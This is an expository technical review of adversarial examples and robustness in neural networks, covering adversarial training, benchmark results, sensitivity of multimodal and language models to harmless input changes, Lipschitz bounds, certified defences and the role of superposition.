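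The network trained on adversarial examples misclassified about 40 fewer of MNIST's 10,000 test images than one trained with weight decay, and about 10 fewer than one trained with dropout, a difference that could easily be chance. Test error improved only when the researchers made adversarial examples from the output of each layer, rather than from the input images alone, and used them to train the layers above. They reported the error on ordinary digits but not whether the network had become harder to fool.

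Researchers later made resistance itself the goal. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing framework, credits Madry and colleagues with writing adversarial training as a problem with two parts:

minimise over W the average of [ maximise over r the loss(x + r, y; W) ], with every |rᵢ| ≤ ε.

The inner part looks for the change r that most worsens the network's prediction of the correct label y, and the outer part adjusts the weights W to reduce that damage. The 2013 search fixed the label and minimised the size of the change, whereas this one limits the size of the change and looks for the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, for each pixel value.

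Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after the worst change within the limit. It is difficult to measure because nobody can check every possible change, and a weak search makes a network look robust when it isn't. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein combined four search methods into a standard test called AutoAttack and applied it to more than 50 defended models. Most had lower robust accuracy than reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack is now the main test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that also accepts evaluations tailored to a particular defence.

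### The best robust classifiers and what they give up

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from this leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on three benchmarks. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of ten.

| Benchmark and limit per pixel value | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
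|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Bunzel's comparison dates from July 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so these were still the leaderboard's records. Someone may have done better without submitting it.

Models have become more robust since 2013, when an average distortion of 0.0065 was enough to fool AlexNet on every photograph tested. The best robust ImageNet model now classifies 62% of images correctly even when each pixel value can change by up to 0.0157 (four steps out of 255), but it still fails on the rest.

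The last column of the table overstates how much accuracy models lose by being made robust, because the best ordinary models may also have better designs or more training data. Bunzel therefore compared 90 robust models with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture. On average, the robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The true loss on ImageNet is probably somewhat larger, because Bunzel used ordinary models trained with older methods when improved versions were available.

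The drop in accuracy also depends on how large a change is allowed. Another CIFAR-10 track allows any change with a total length of up to 0.5, whereas changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7. The same kind of comparison on this track shows a drop of only 4.0 points, and the best model has a robust accuracy of 87.3%.

In 2013, by contrast, training on adversarial examples improved ordinary accuracy. The network was small, and without this training it misclassified none of its training digits but 1.6% of new ones. It was overfitting, so almost any extra training data may have helped. Modern adversarial training is much harder because it requires the network to give correct answers throughout a region around each image.

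All three records in the table use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method applied after training that replaces hidden activations close to their average with that average. Small changes to the input then have less effect on later layers. A defence like this could make a standard test overestimate robustness, so *MeanSparse* also reports results from a search designed to take the method into account. This search reduced accuracy further, but a significant part of the improvement remained. It was run on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, so it is weaker evidence about the record holders.

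### Current multimodal models

The leaderboard covers classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. Most people now use multimodal models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. Several recent studies tested whether harmless changes alter those answers. The researchers didn't choose the changes to fool a model, so these are not adversarial examples in the 2013 sense. If anything, they are an easier test than adversarial changes of similar size.

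Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the part pushed off one edge around to the other. Asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" for the original but "no" after a two-pixel shift. On a set of 560 images, shifts changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of the images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. Rotation by 30 degrees was the most disruptive change for most of the open models, and *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) also found rotation to be the worst of the changes it tested. Rotation can change the correct answer to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, but a shift of a few pixels rarely can.

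Newer models still have this problem. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made photographs and diagrams for physics questions slightly brighter or darker, by about half a photographic stop. They made 15 versions of each image and counted an answer as unstable if any version changed it. 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's were unstable, although both models got more than 90% of the original questions right. For two smaller open models, the figures were 47.6% and 62.4%.

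Those percentages don't measure the share of altered images that changed an answer. For GPT-5.5, that share could be anywhere from 0.6%, if only one version in 15 changed each unstable answer, to 9.6%, if all 15 did. Some of the instability in the commercial models could also come from random variation between runs, which Jung and colleagues avoided in the open models by using deterministic settings.

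Randomness is unlikely to explain all of the changes, because different models tended to be unstable on the same questions. Of the 41 questions on which GPT-5.5 changed its answer, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31, compared with about 20 expected by chance. These could be hard questions on which many models are nearly tied between answers.

A longer answer has more points where two next words are almost equally likely, and at each one a small change to the image can alter the rest of the answer. In one case, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the same text for two nearly identical images until it chose "a" for one and "another" for the other, then reached different conclusions. Jung and colleagues found that when two versions of an image led to different next words, the gap in probability between the model's top two choices was below 0.3 in 93% of cases, compared with 12% elsewhere.

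Changes that altered the answer moved the hidden activations about as far as changes that didn't, 15.2 and 15.6 on average, but in different directions. This resembles the difference reported in 2013 between adversarial changes and noise, but in hidden activations instead of pixels.

In medicine, such instability could have serious consequences. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) asked models whether a lesion was on the left, the right or both sides. Reversing the order of the images changed GPT-5.4's answer in 22% of cases for one type of MRI scan and 28% for another, most often by swapping left and right. Rewording the question changed 14.0% and 12.5% of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more stable, but reversing the images changed at least 10% of its answers for each type of scan.

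### Prompt formatting

Language models have no direct equivalent of the smallest change to an image, because text can't vary gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. For example, a comma can't become slightly more like a semicolon. Researchers therefore make changes to the text that shouldn't affect the answer and measure how the model's score changes.

In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples at the start of a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A Llama model almost nine times the size of Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate but no more stable. Naming the separator in the prompt helped,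 raising Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

GPT-4o had the widest gap, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Its average over all separators was 69.3%, so the question mark was an exceptionally bad case. Earlier studies found gaps about as wide or wider. Su and colleagues cite a study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changed scores by up to 76 points, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. These gaps are all between extremes, so they show how much a poor choice of format can lower scores but not how much a typical change affects them.

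Some of the gaps may come from the scoring. Suppose a program accepts only a single letter as an answer. If one format leads a model to write "B" and another leads it to write "The correct option is B", the program marks the second answer wrong even though the model chose the same option. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. When a language model judged the answers instead, accuracy rose and varied much less between prompts.

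*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a more recent case that scoring can't easily explain. GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with a standard prompt containing worked examples, while two Claude models scored above 87% on all five. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, although only about half of the correct answers were "yes". With a simpler prompt, that rate fell to 45.5%. The model could evidently tell the cases apart, but the original prompt kept it from doing so.

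*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers introduced typos, split words, added spaces and rephrased questions, and checked that the questions still contained the information needed to answer them. The most harmful change to individual words lowered the average score by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, similar to the drops for the open models. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these figures may understate its ability.

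A single kind of change also altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Models with nearly equal scores can swap places easily, and because each condition was run only once, some swaps could be due to chance. The result is still a practical warning, because many published comparisons rely on equally small differences and a single prompt.

In Romanou and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4.5, asking the model to reason before answering raised its accuracy but only slightly reduced the average loss caused by word-level changes, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

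Some changes to a prompt make almost no difference. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with one of three instructions: to answer the question, to act as an expert instructor and work through the options, or to reply with only a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores this high leave little room for variation, but two small models that scored only about 60% showed no significant differences either. Ku changed the instructions but not the questions, whereas the most damaging changes in *Brittlebench* altered the wording of the questions.

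## How steep a network can be

The networks that Szegedy and colleagues called "fairly discontinuous" in 2013 are continuous but steep. Some newer networks are discontinuous, so an arbitrarily small change to the input can change the output by a fixed amount.

### Where a network can jump

A network of ReLU layers is piecewise linear. Each unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output that depends linearly on its input. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a largest possible connected set of inputs on which the network is linear. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ such regions, because each region corresponds to a pattern of units being on or off. The linear functions on neighbouring regions agree along their shared border, so the output bends there but doesn't jump. Sigmoid units,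 which the 2013 digit classifiers used, give smooth curves.

Depth can make a continuous function very steep. Two ReLU units can compute ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Passing the result through the same calculation again gives two peaks with slopes of 4 and −4. Ten rounds use 20 units and give 512 peaks with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024, so moving x by less than 0.001 can take the output from 0 to 1. Montúfar and colleagues compare this process to repeatedly folding the input space.

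A classifier with more than one label can't have a finite Lipschitz constant, because the predicted label jumps even when the scores don't. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers who call a classifier Lipschitz mean that its scores are Lipschitz.

In a mixture-of-experts model, such as the Qwen model described earlier, the output itself can jump. Suppose a router gives three experts scores of 2, 1.000 and 0.999, and the model uses the top two. If it weights them in proportion to the exponentials of their scores, the second expert's weight is about 0.27. A tiny change to the input can push the third expert's score above the second's. If the second expert's output is 3 and the third's is −2, the model's output drops by 0.27 × 5, or about 1.3, however tiny the change.

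Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, propose removing these jumps by gradually blending in the next expert near a tie. This makes the function continuous, and it improved performance in their language and vision experiments.

The attention layers of transformers are continuous, but they have no finite Lipschitz constant when their inputs can be arbitrarily large. They multiply parts of the input by each other, much as x² multiplies x by itself, and the slope of x² is 2x, which has no upper bound.

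### Multiplying the layers' bounds

The 2013 bound applies to networks without attention or routing, and it follows from two facts about a layer that computes ReLU(Wu + b). If the layer's input u changes by r, the value inside the ReLU changes by Wr. The length of Wr is at most s‖r‖, where s is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W can stretch any vector. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the layer's output also changes by at most s‖r‖. The next layer can stretch this change by at most its own largest singular value, and so on. For K layers,

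L ≤ s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K.

A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a sigmoid layer contributes a factor of at most s/4. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, contributes at most 1.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated these factors for AlexNet. The five convolutional layers have bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 793,000. The product leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, whose bounds depend on a constant that the paper doesn't give.

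The true Lipschitz constant can be far below the product, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose one matrix triples the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and triples the second. Each has a largest singular value of 3, so the bound is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by only 1.5.

Even an exact Lipschitz constant says nothing about adversarial examples by itself. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 makes it 1,000 times steeper but leaves every label unchanged. What matters is how far the top score leads the others compared with how fast that lead can shrink. If the scores as a whole change by at most L‖r‖, the difference between any two of them changes by at most √2 L‖r‖. The label therefore can't change as long as

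‖r‖ < lead / (√2 L).

A small L and a large lead make this radius large, and no adversarial example can lie within it. A large L makes the radius tiny, but the nearest adversarial example may still be much further away. If AlexNet's top score led by 10, the bound of 793,000 would guarantee an unchanged label only for changes shorter than 0.000009. Changing one pixel value by a single step out of 255 is about 440 times as long.

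In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 network gave one CIFAR-10 image a top score 10.2 above the next highest, and this lead fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. The lead therefore shrank at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, which is steep but far below AlexNet's bound of 793,000. The networks are different, so the comparison doesn't show how loose AlexNet's bound is.

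### Dense like the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to explain how a network could do so well on new images when adversarial examples lay so close to them. They guessed that these examples are rare but dense, like the rational numbers. A set is dense if every ball, however small, contains one of its members. The rational numbers are dense on the number line, although their total length is zero.

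Because the network is continuous, its adversarial examples cannot be dense among images in the way that the rational numbers are dense among the reals. If the network classifies an image correctly and the correct label scores strictly highest, some ball around that image contains no adversarial examples. Similarly, if a wrong label scores strictly highest for an adversarial example, the network gives that label to every image in some ball around it. Adversarial examples therefore fill regions with positive volume, whereas the rational numbers have zero volume.

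Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed such regions directly. They moved a handwritten digit in an adversarial direction and found that the network kept giving the wrong answer over a wide range of distances. They concluded that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and that adversarial examples are not scattered through space in fine pockets.

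The argument also works for mixture-of-experts models, except at an exact tie between experts. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that within any fixed ball, the volume within a given distance of a tie shrinks towards zero as that distance does, because the ties lie on a finite number of flat surfaces. They point out that this doesn't follow just from the ties having no volume, since a set with no volume, such as the rational numbers, can still be close to every point.

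The weaker claim, that an adversarial example lies near almost every test image, still holds, and it doesn't require a dense set. In a space with many dimensions, a single flat boundary can be close to almost every point. On a line from −10 to 10, a random point is on average 5 away from the middle. In a ball of radius 10 with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel in an image of a digit, a random point is typically only about 0.36 from a flat boundary through the centre. Most points in the ball are nearly 10 from its centre, but that distance is spread over 784 directions, and only one of them is perpendicular to the boundary.

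### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear function is enough to produce adversarial examples. If a linear score has n weights, each equal to m or −m, then changing every input value by ε in the direction that raises the score adds mε per input, or nmε in total. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically changes by only √n × mε. The first change therefore moves the score √n times as far.

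A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. If each weight is 0.01 in size, an aligned change of 0.007 per value, less than two steps out of 255, moves the score by 10.5. A random change of the same size typically moves it by 0.027. The Lipschitz constant of this score is only about 3.9, so a gently sloping function can be very sensitive to changes that are small in every pixel, because it adds up so many of them.

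Goodfellow and colleagues computed the slope of a deep network's loss with respect to each pixel, then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increased the loss. If the network is nearly linear around the image, this single step should work about as well as the slow search used in 2013. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%, although people could still read the digits easily.

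Their account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a change aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with another's. To test this, they altered digits to fool the deeper network and gave them to two other models. Among digits that both it and the deeper network got wrong, a linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deeper network 84.6% of the time. By the same measure, a radial basis function network, whose confidence falls off with distance from a stored point, agreed with the deeper network only 54.3% of the time. This fits the idea that shared linear behaviour causes much of the transfer, though even 54.3% is far higher than if the models chose randomly among the nine wrong digits.

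*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation by examining the linear regions between images and their adversarial versions. An image and its adversarial version usually lay in different regions, and the adversarial direction crossed more regions than a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out the strict version, in which both images share one linear region. But the explanation still works if the slopes in successive regions point in roughly the same direction, just as a path made of many short straight pieces can be nearly straight. The number of crossings doesn't show how much the slope changes at each one.

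### Noise and a flat boundary

Similar arithmetic explains why random noise did so little harm to accuracy in 2013. For the network with two layers of 200 units, the average adversarial distortion of 0.065 corresponds to a distance of 0.065 × 28 = 1.82. Suppose a flat boundary between the right label and a wrong one lies at this distance from a digit. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel has a total length greater than 1.82, but its standard deviation in the direction of the boundary is also 0.1. To cross the boundary, the noise would have to reach 18.2 standard deviations in that direction, which has a probability below 10⁻⁷³. The network made no errors with this noise.

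The calculation underestimates the errors from stronger noise. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the boundary is 6.1 standard deviations away, so fewer than one digit in a billion should cross it, but the network misclassified 4.3%. Counting a boundary for each of the nine wrong labels would raise the prediction at most ninefold. Some digits are closer to a boundary than average, but even at a distance of 0.5, this noise would carry a digit across only about 5% of the time. Curved boundaries probably explain much of the remaining errors, because noise can then carry a digit across them in many directions.

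### The law of robustness

So far, L has described a network after training. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) asked how small it could possibly be for a function with p adjustable parameters that fits n training examples with d input values each. They proved that, with high probability,

L ≥ constant × √(nd / p),

apart from logarithmic factors. A function that barely has enough parameters to fit the data must therefore be steep somewhere, and a much smoother fit needs about d times as many parameters.

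The theorem has several assumptions:

- The function changes smoothly as its parameters change, and the parameters are not enormous.
- The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
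- The labels contain some random noise, which the inputs can't predict.
- The function fits the training labels more closely than the noise would allow if it had learned only the true pattern, so it must have memorised some of the noise.

The proof uses isoperimetry to limit how well a smooth function can match random labels. If the inputs are scaled to length about 1, the chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

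For the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, nd is about 47 million. If we ignore the constants in the law, a model with 60,000 parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least √784, or 28. With 47 million parameters, the minimum falls to about 1. The law allows the larger model a smoother fit but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so adding parameters doesn't by itself make a network robust.

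Bubeck and Sellke also estimated that a good robust model for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They called this estimate highly speculative. It uses an effective dimension much smaller than the number of pixels, because pixels in real images depend on one another.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for more general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n, rather than nd, may be enough. The original theorem measures error by squared differences, which suits predicting numbers better than choosing labels. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension of the theorem by Das and colleagues to a family of losses that includes those commonly used for classification.

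The law doesn't explain the 2013 finding that adversarial examples lie near practically every image. The Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest place in the function, which could be far from most images. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even when its average squared slope is exponentially small.

### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence proves that no change to the input shorter than a given length can alter a particular prediction. One approach is to build a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. Many later designs instead use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so each layer's bound is exactly 1 and so is the product of the bounds. Training also has to encourage large leads, because otherwise the guaranteed distances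 would be too small to be useful. One network of this type guaranteed its prediction up to a distance of 0.24 on the CIFAR-10 image that ResNet-56 could be made to misclassify within 0.07.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to 2 billion parameters. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of images that the network is guaranteed to classify correctly under any change up to the given distance.

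| Dataset | Guaranteed distance | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, and the CIFAR-10 network also learned from artificially generated images.

The other main approach, randomised smoothing, works with almost any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If a share p of the noisy copies gets that label, the guaranteed distance is

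R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This is the flat-boundary calculation in reverse, since a flat boundary at distance R would leave exactly the share p of copies on the right side. As Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, explain, Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the guarantee holds for any base classifier, so the real boundary doesn't have to be flat. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The guarantee applies to the majority vote and not to the original network's single answer.

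With this method, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at a distance of 0.5. An existing diffusion model removed the added noise from each copy, and an existing classifier then labelled it. The accuracy is far better than in the Lipschitz-based results, but the guarantee is only statistical, because p is estimated from a sample. The method also takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, which comes to more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 images. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the guarantee at 99.9% confidence extends only to about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify, so Sun and colleagues choose a different σ for each image.

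These guaranteed distances are small for photographs. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 1 is a distortion of about 0.0026, or two thirds of a step on a 255-step scale. The changes that fooled AlexNet had an average length of about 2.5. The robust ImageNet models on the public leaderboard are tested against changes of up to 4/255 per value, which can have a length of about 6.1 in an image of this size. Their robust accuracy is higher than the certified accuracy in the table, but it is based on failed attacks rather than a proof.

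A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it will give the same wrong answer for all nearby images. Software bugs can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws in one widely used program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST's test images up to a distance of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Some programs also estimate a layer's largest singular value with a method that approaches it from below. If they stop too early, L is too small and the guaranteed distance is too large.

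Ordinary attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, which is a serious obstacle to certifying transformers. Researchers have built modified versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. For text, Abad Rocamora and colleagues have developed certificates based on the number of edits instead of distance, which cover any change of up to a certain number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

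## Whether mixed units cause fragile outputs

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues presented their two claims together without suggesting that one property might cause the other. Superposition, in which a layer represents features in overlapping directions, might link them. The overlap makes units respond to mixtures of features, and an attacker might use it to create a false signal. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, and several groups have since tested it.

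### How overlaps add up

Suppose an activation vector h is a sum of feature directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1 and each multiplied by the strength of its feature, a₁, a₂ and so on. To read feature j, a later layer takes the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every i except j.

The first term is the true strength of the feature. The second is interference from the others, and it is zero if all the directions are at right angles. On ordinary inputs few features are present, so the interference is usually small enough for a negative bias and a ReLU to remove.

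For example, suppose a "dog" feature has a dot product of 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features, and the bias is −0.3. If one unrelated feature is fully present in an image without a dog, the dog reading is 0.1, which the bias removes. But an attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.05 each adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading, which leaves a false signal of 0.2 after the bias. As with the pixels in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. If the features did not overlap, the attacker would have to change the dog feature itself.

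The increase in sensitivity is modest, however. Changes to the features with a total length of ε can move the reading by at most ε√(1 + Σ(vⱼ · vᵢ)²), compared with ε when nothing overlaps. In the dog example, the limit is about 1.4ε. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect compounds because false signals in one layer become inputs to the next. Ten layers that each multiplied a change by 1.4 would together multiply it by about 30, but only if the most sensitive directions lined up from layer to layer.

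Mixed units alone would not make outputs fragile. For example, two units can represent two features along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both units respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so changing one feature doesn't affect the reading of the other. The 2013 claim about units could therefore be true of a layer in which no features interfere.

### Vulnerability in small networks

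Elhage and colleagues limited each attack on their toy model to 10% of the average length of an input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as long as the inputs. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of this applied to real networks, since good explanations of adversarial examples that didn't involve superposition already existed.

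Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with networks that compress 100 equally important features into 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in anywhere from 10% to 100% of inputs. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, but vulnerability dipped markedly where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount.

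Making features rarer also changes the inputs used to test the network, so this experiment doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should hide the effect rather than create it, because fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. Adversarial training gives a cleaner comparison, since it changes the network while the features stay as common as before. Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs had fewer features per dimension and were harder to fool. However, they were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so they probably differed in other ways too.

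### Indirect measures in ResNet18

In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly. They took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths, and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on each network's activations. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Superposition should make reconstruction harder, because the SAE has more features to cover and more of them are active at once. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for the difference except that the more robust networks had less superposition.

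An alternative explanation may be that robust networks discard fine detail. Suppose the activations of one network vary along 10 perpendicular directions and those of another along 100. An SAE that can use only 8 directions at a time will reconstruct the first network's activations much better, although neither network has any superposition. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which removes differences in scale but not in the number of directions. Reconstructing the same activations from principal components would help test this explanation.

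They also found that adversarial images activated more SAE features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated an average of 126 features, while images altered by a strong multi-step attack activated 351. A single-step attack raised the average only to 128. Any unusual input might activate more SAE features, so this is weak evidence that the attacks work through overlaps.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used SAEs differently and got a more mixed result. They calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total SAE activation and defined the number of effective features as

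F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while one feature with 97% and three with 1% each give about 1.2. By their definition, a layer is in superposition when F is larger than the number of units. If superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should lower F. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered F by up to half in the early layers but raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. Across their experiments, adversarial training tended to lower F in small networks and on difficult tasks, and to raise it in large networks and on easy tasks.

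This is evidence against the claim that robust training always reduces superposition. But a layer of 512 units could go from 50 to 100 effective features without any overlap between them. F also doesn't measure the size of the overlaps, which determines the interference in the formula.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues designed an artificial task in which they could check whether each attack was genuine. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. Changing the evidence can change the correct answer, so they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer didn't.

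The network compresses the evidence into a narrow layer and takes the dot product of that layer with a direction w for each class. To move the answer from class s to class t, the best attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to v · (wₜ − wₛ), where v is the direction representing that evidence. Suppose s has the direction (1, 0) and t has (0, 1), so wₜ − wₛ is (−1, 1). If a third class has the direction (0.71, 0.71), the dot product is 0 and the attack doesn't change its evidence. If the third class has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.42 and the attack lowers its evidence. Both arrangements fit three classes into two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine the attack.

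Attacks found by an ordinary search had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted direction for 6 classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about 0. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. The search also follows gradients, so it should find nearly the same direction even if no classes overlap.

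The experiments that varied the overlap are more convincing. When the layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone doesn't explain this drop, since a network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy.

Stevinson and colleagues also varied which pieces of evidence tended to appear together. When the evidence for different classes appeared independently, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Linking the classes in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. When the data tied all the classes into a fixed cycle, the arrangements became nearly identical apart from rotation, and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotation doesn't matter here because it preserves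 dot products. Two networks can therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks even if none of their individual units match.

### Vision transformers with a narrowed layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores for CIFAR-10. They used only the final weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other eight classes. They compared these predictions with the slopes of the scores with respect to the pixels. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

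| Units in the narrowed layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and measured effects | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The predictions worked best when the overlaps were largest, as the theory suggests. But part of this agreement is unavoidable because ten scores computed from only two numbers can't change independently. The same pattern appeared in networks without a narrowed layer when strong weight decay made their activations vary along fewer directions.

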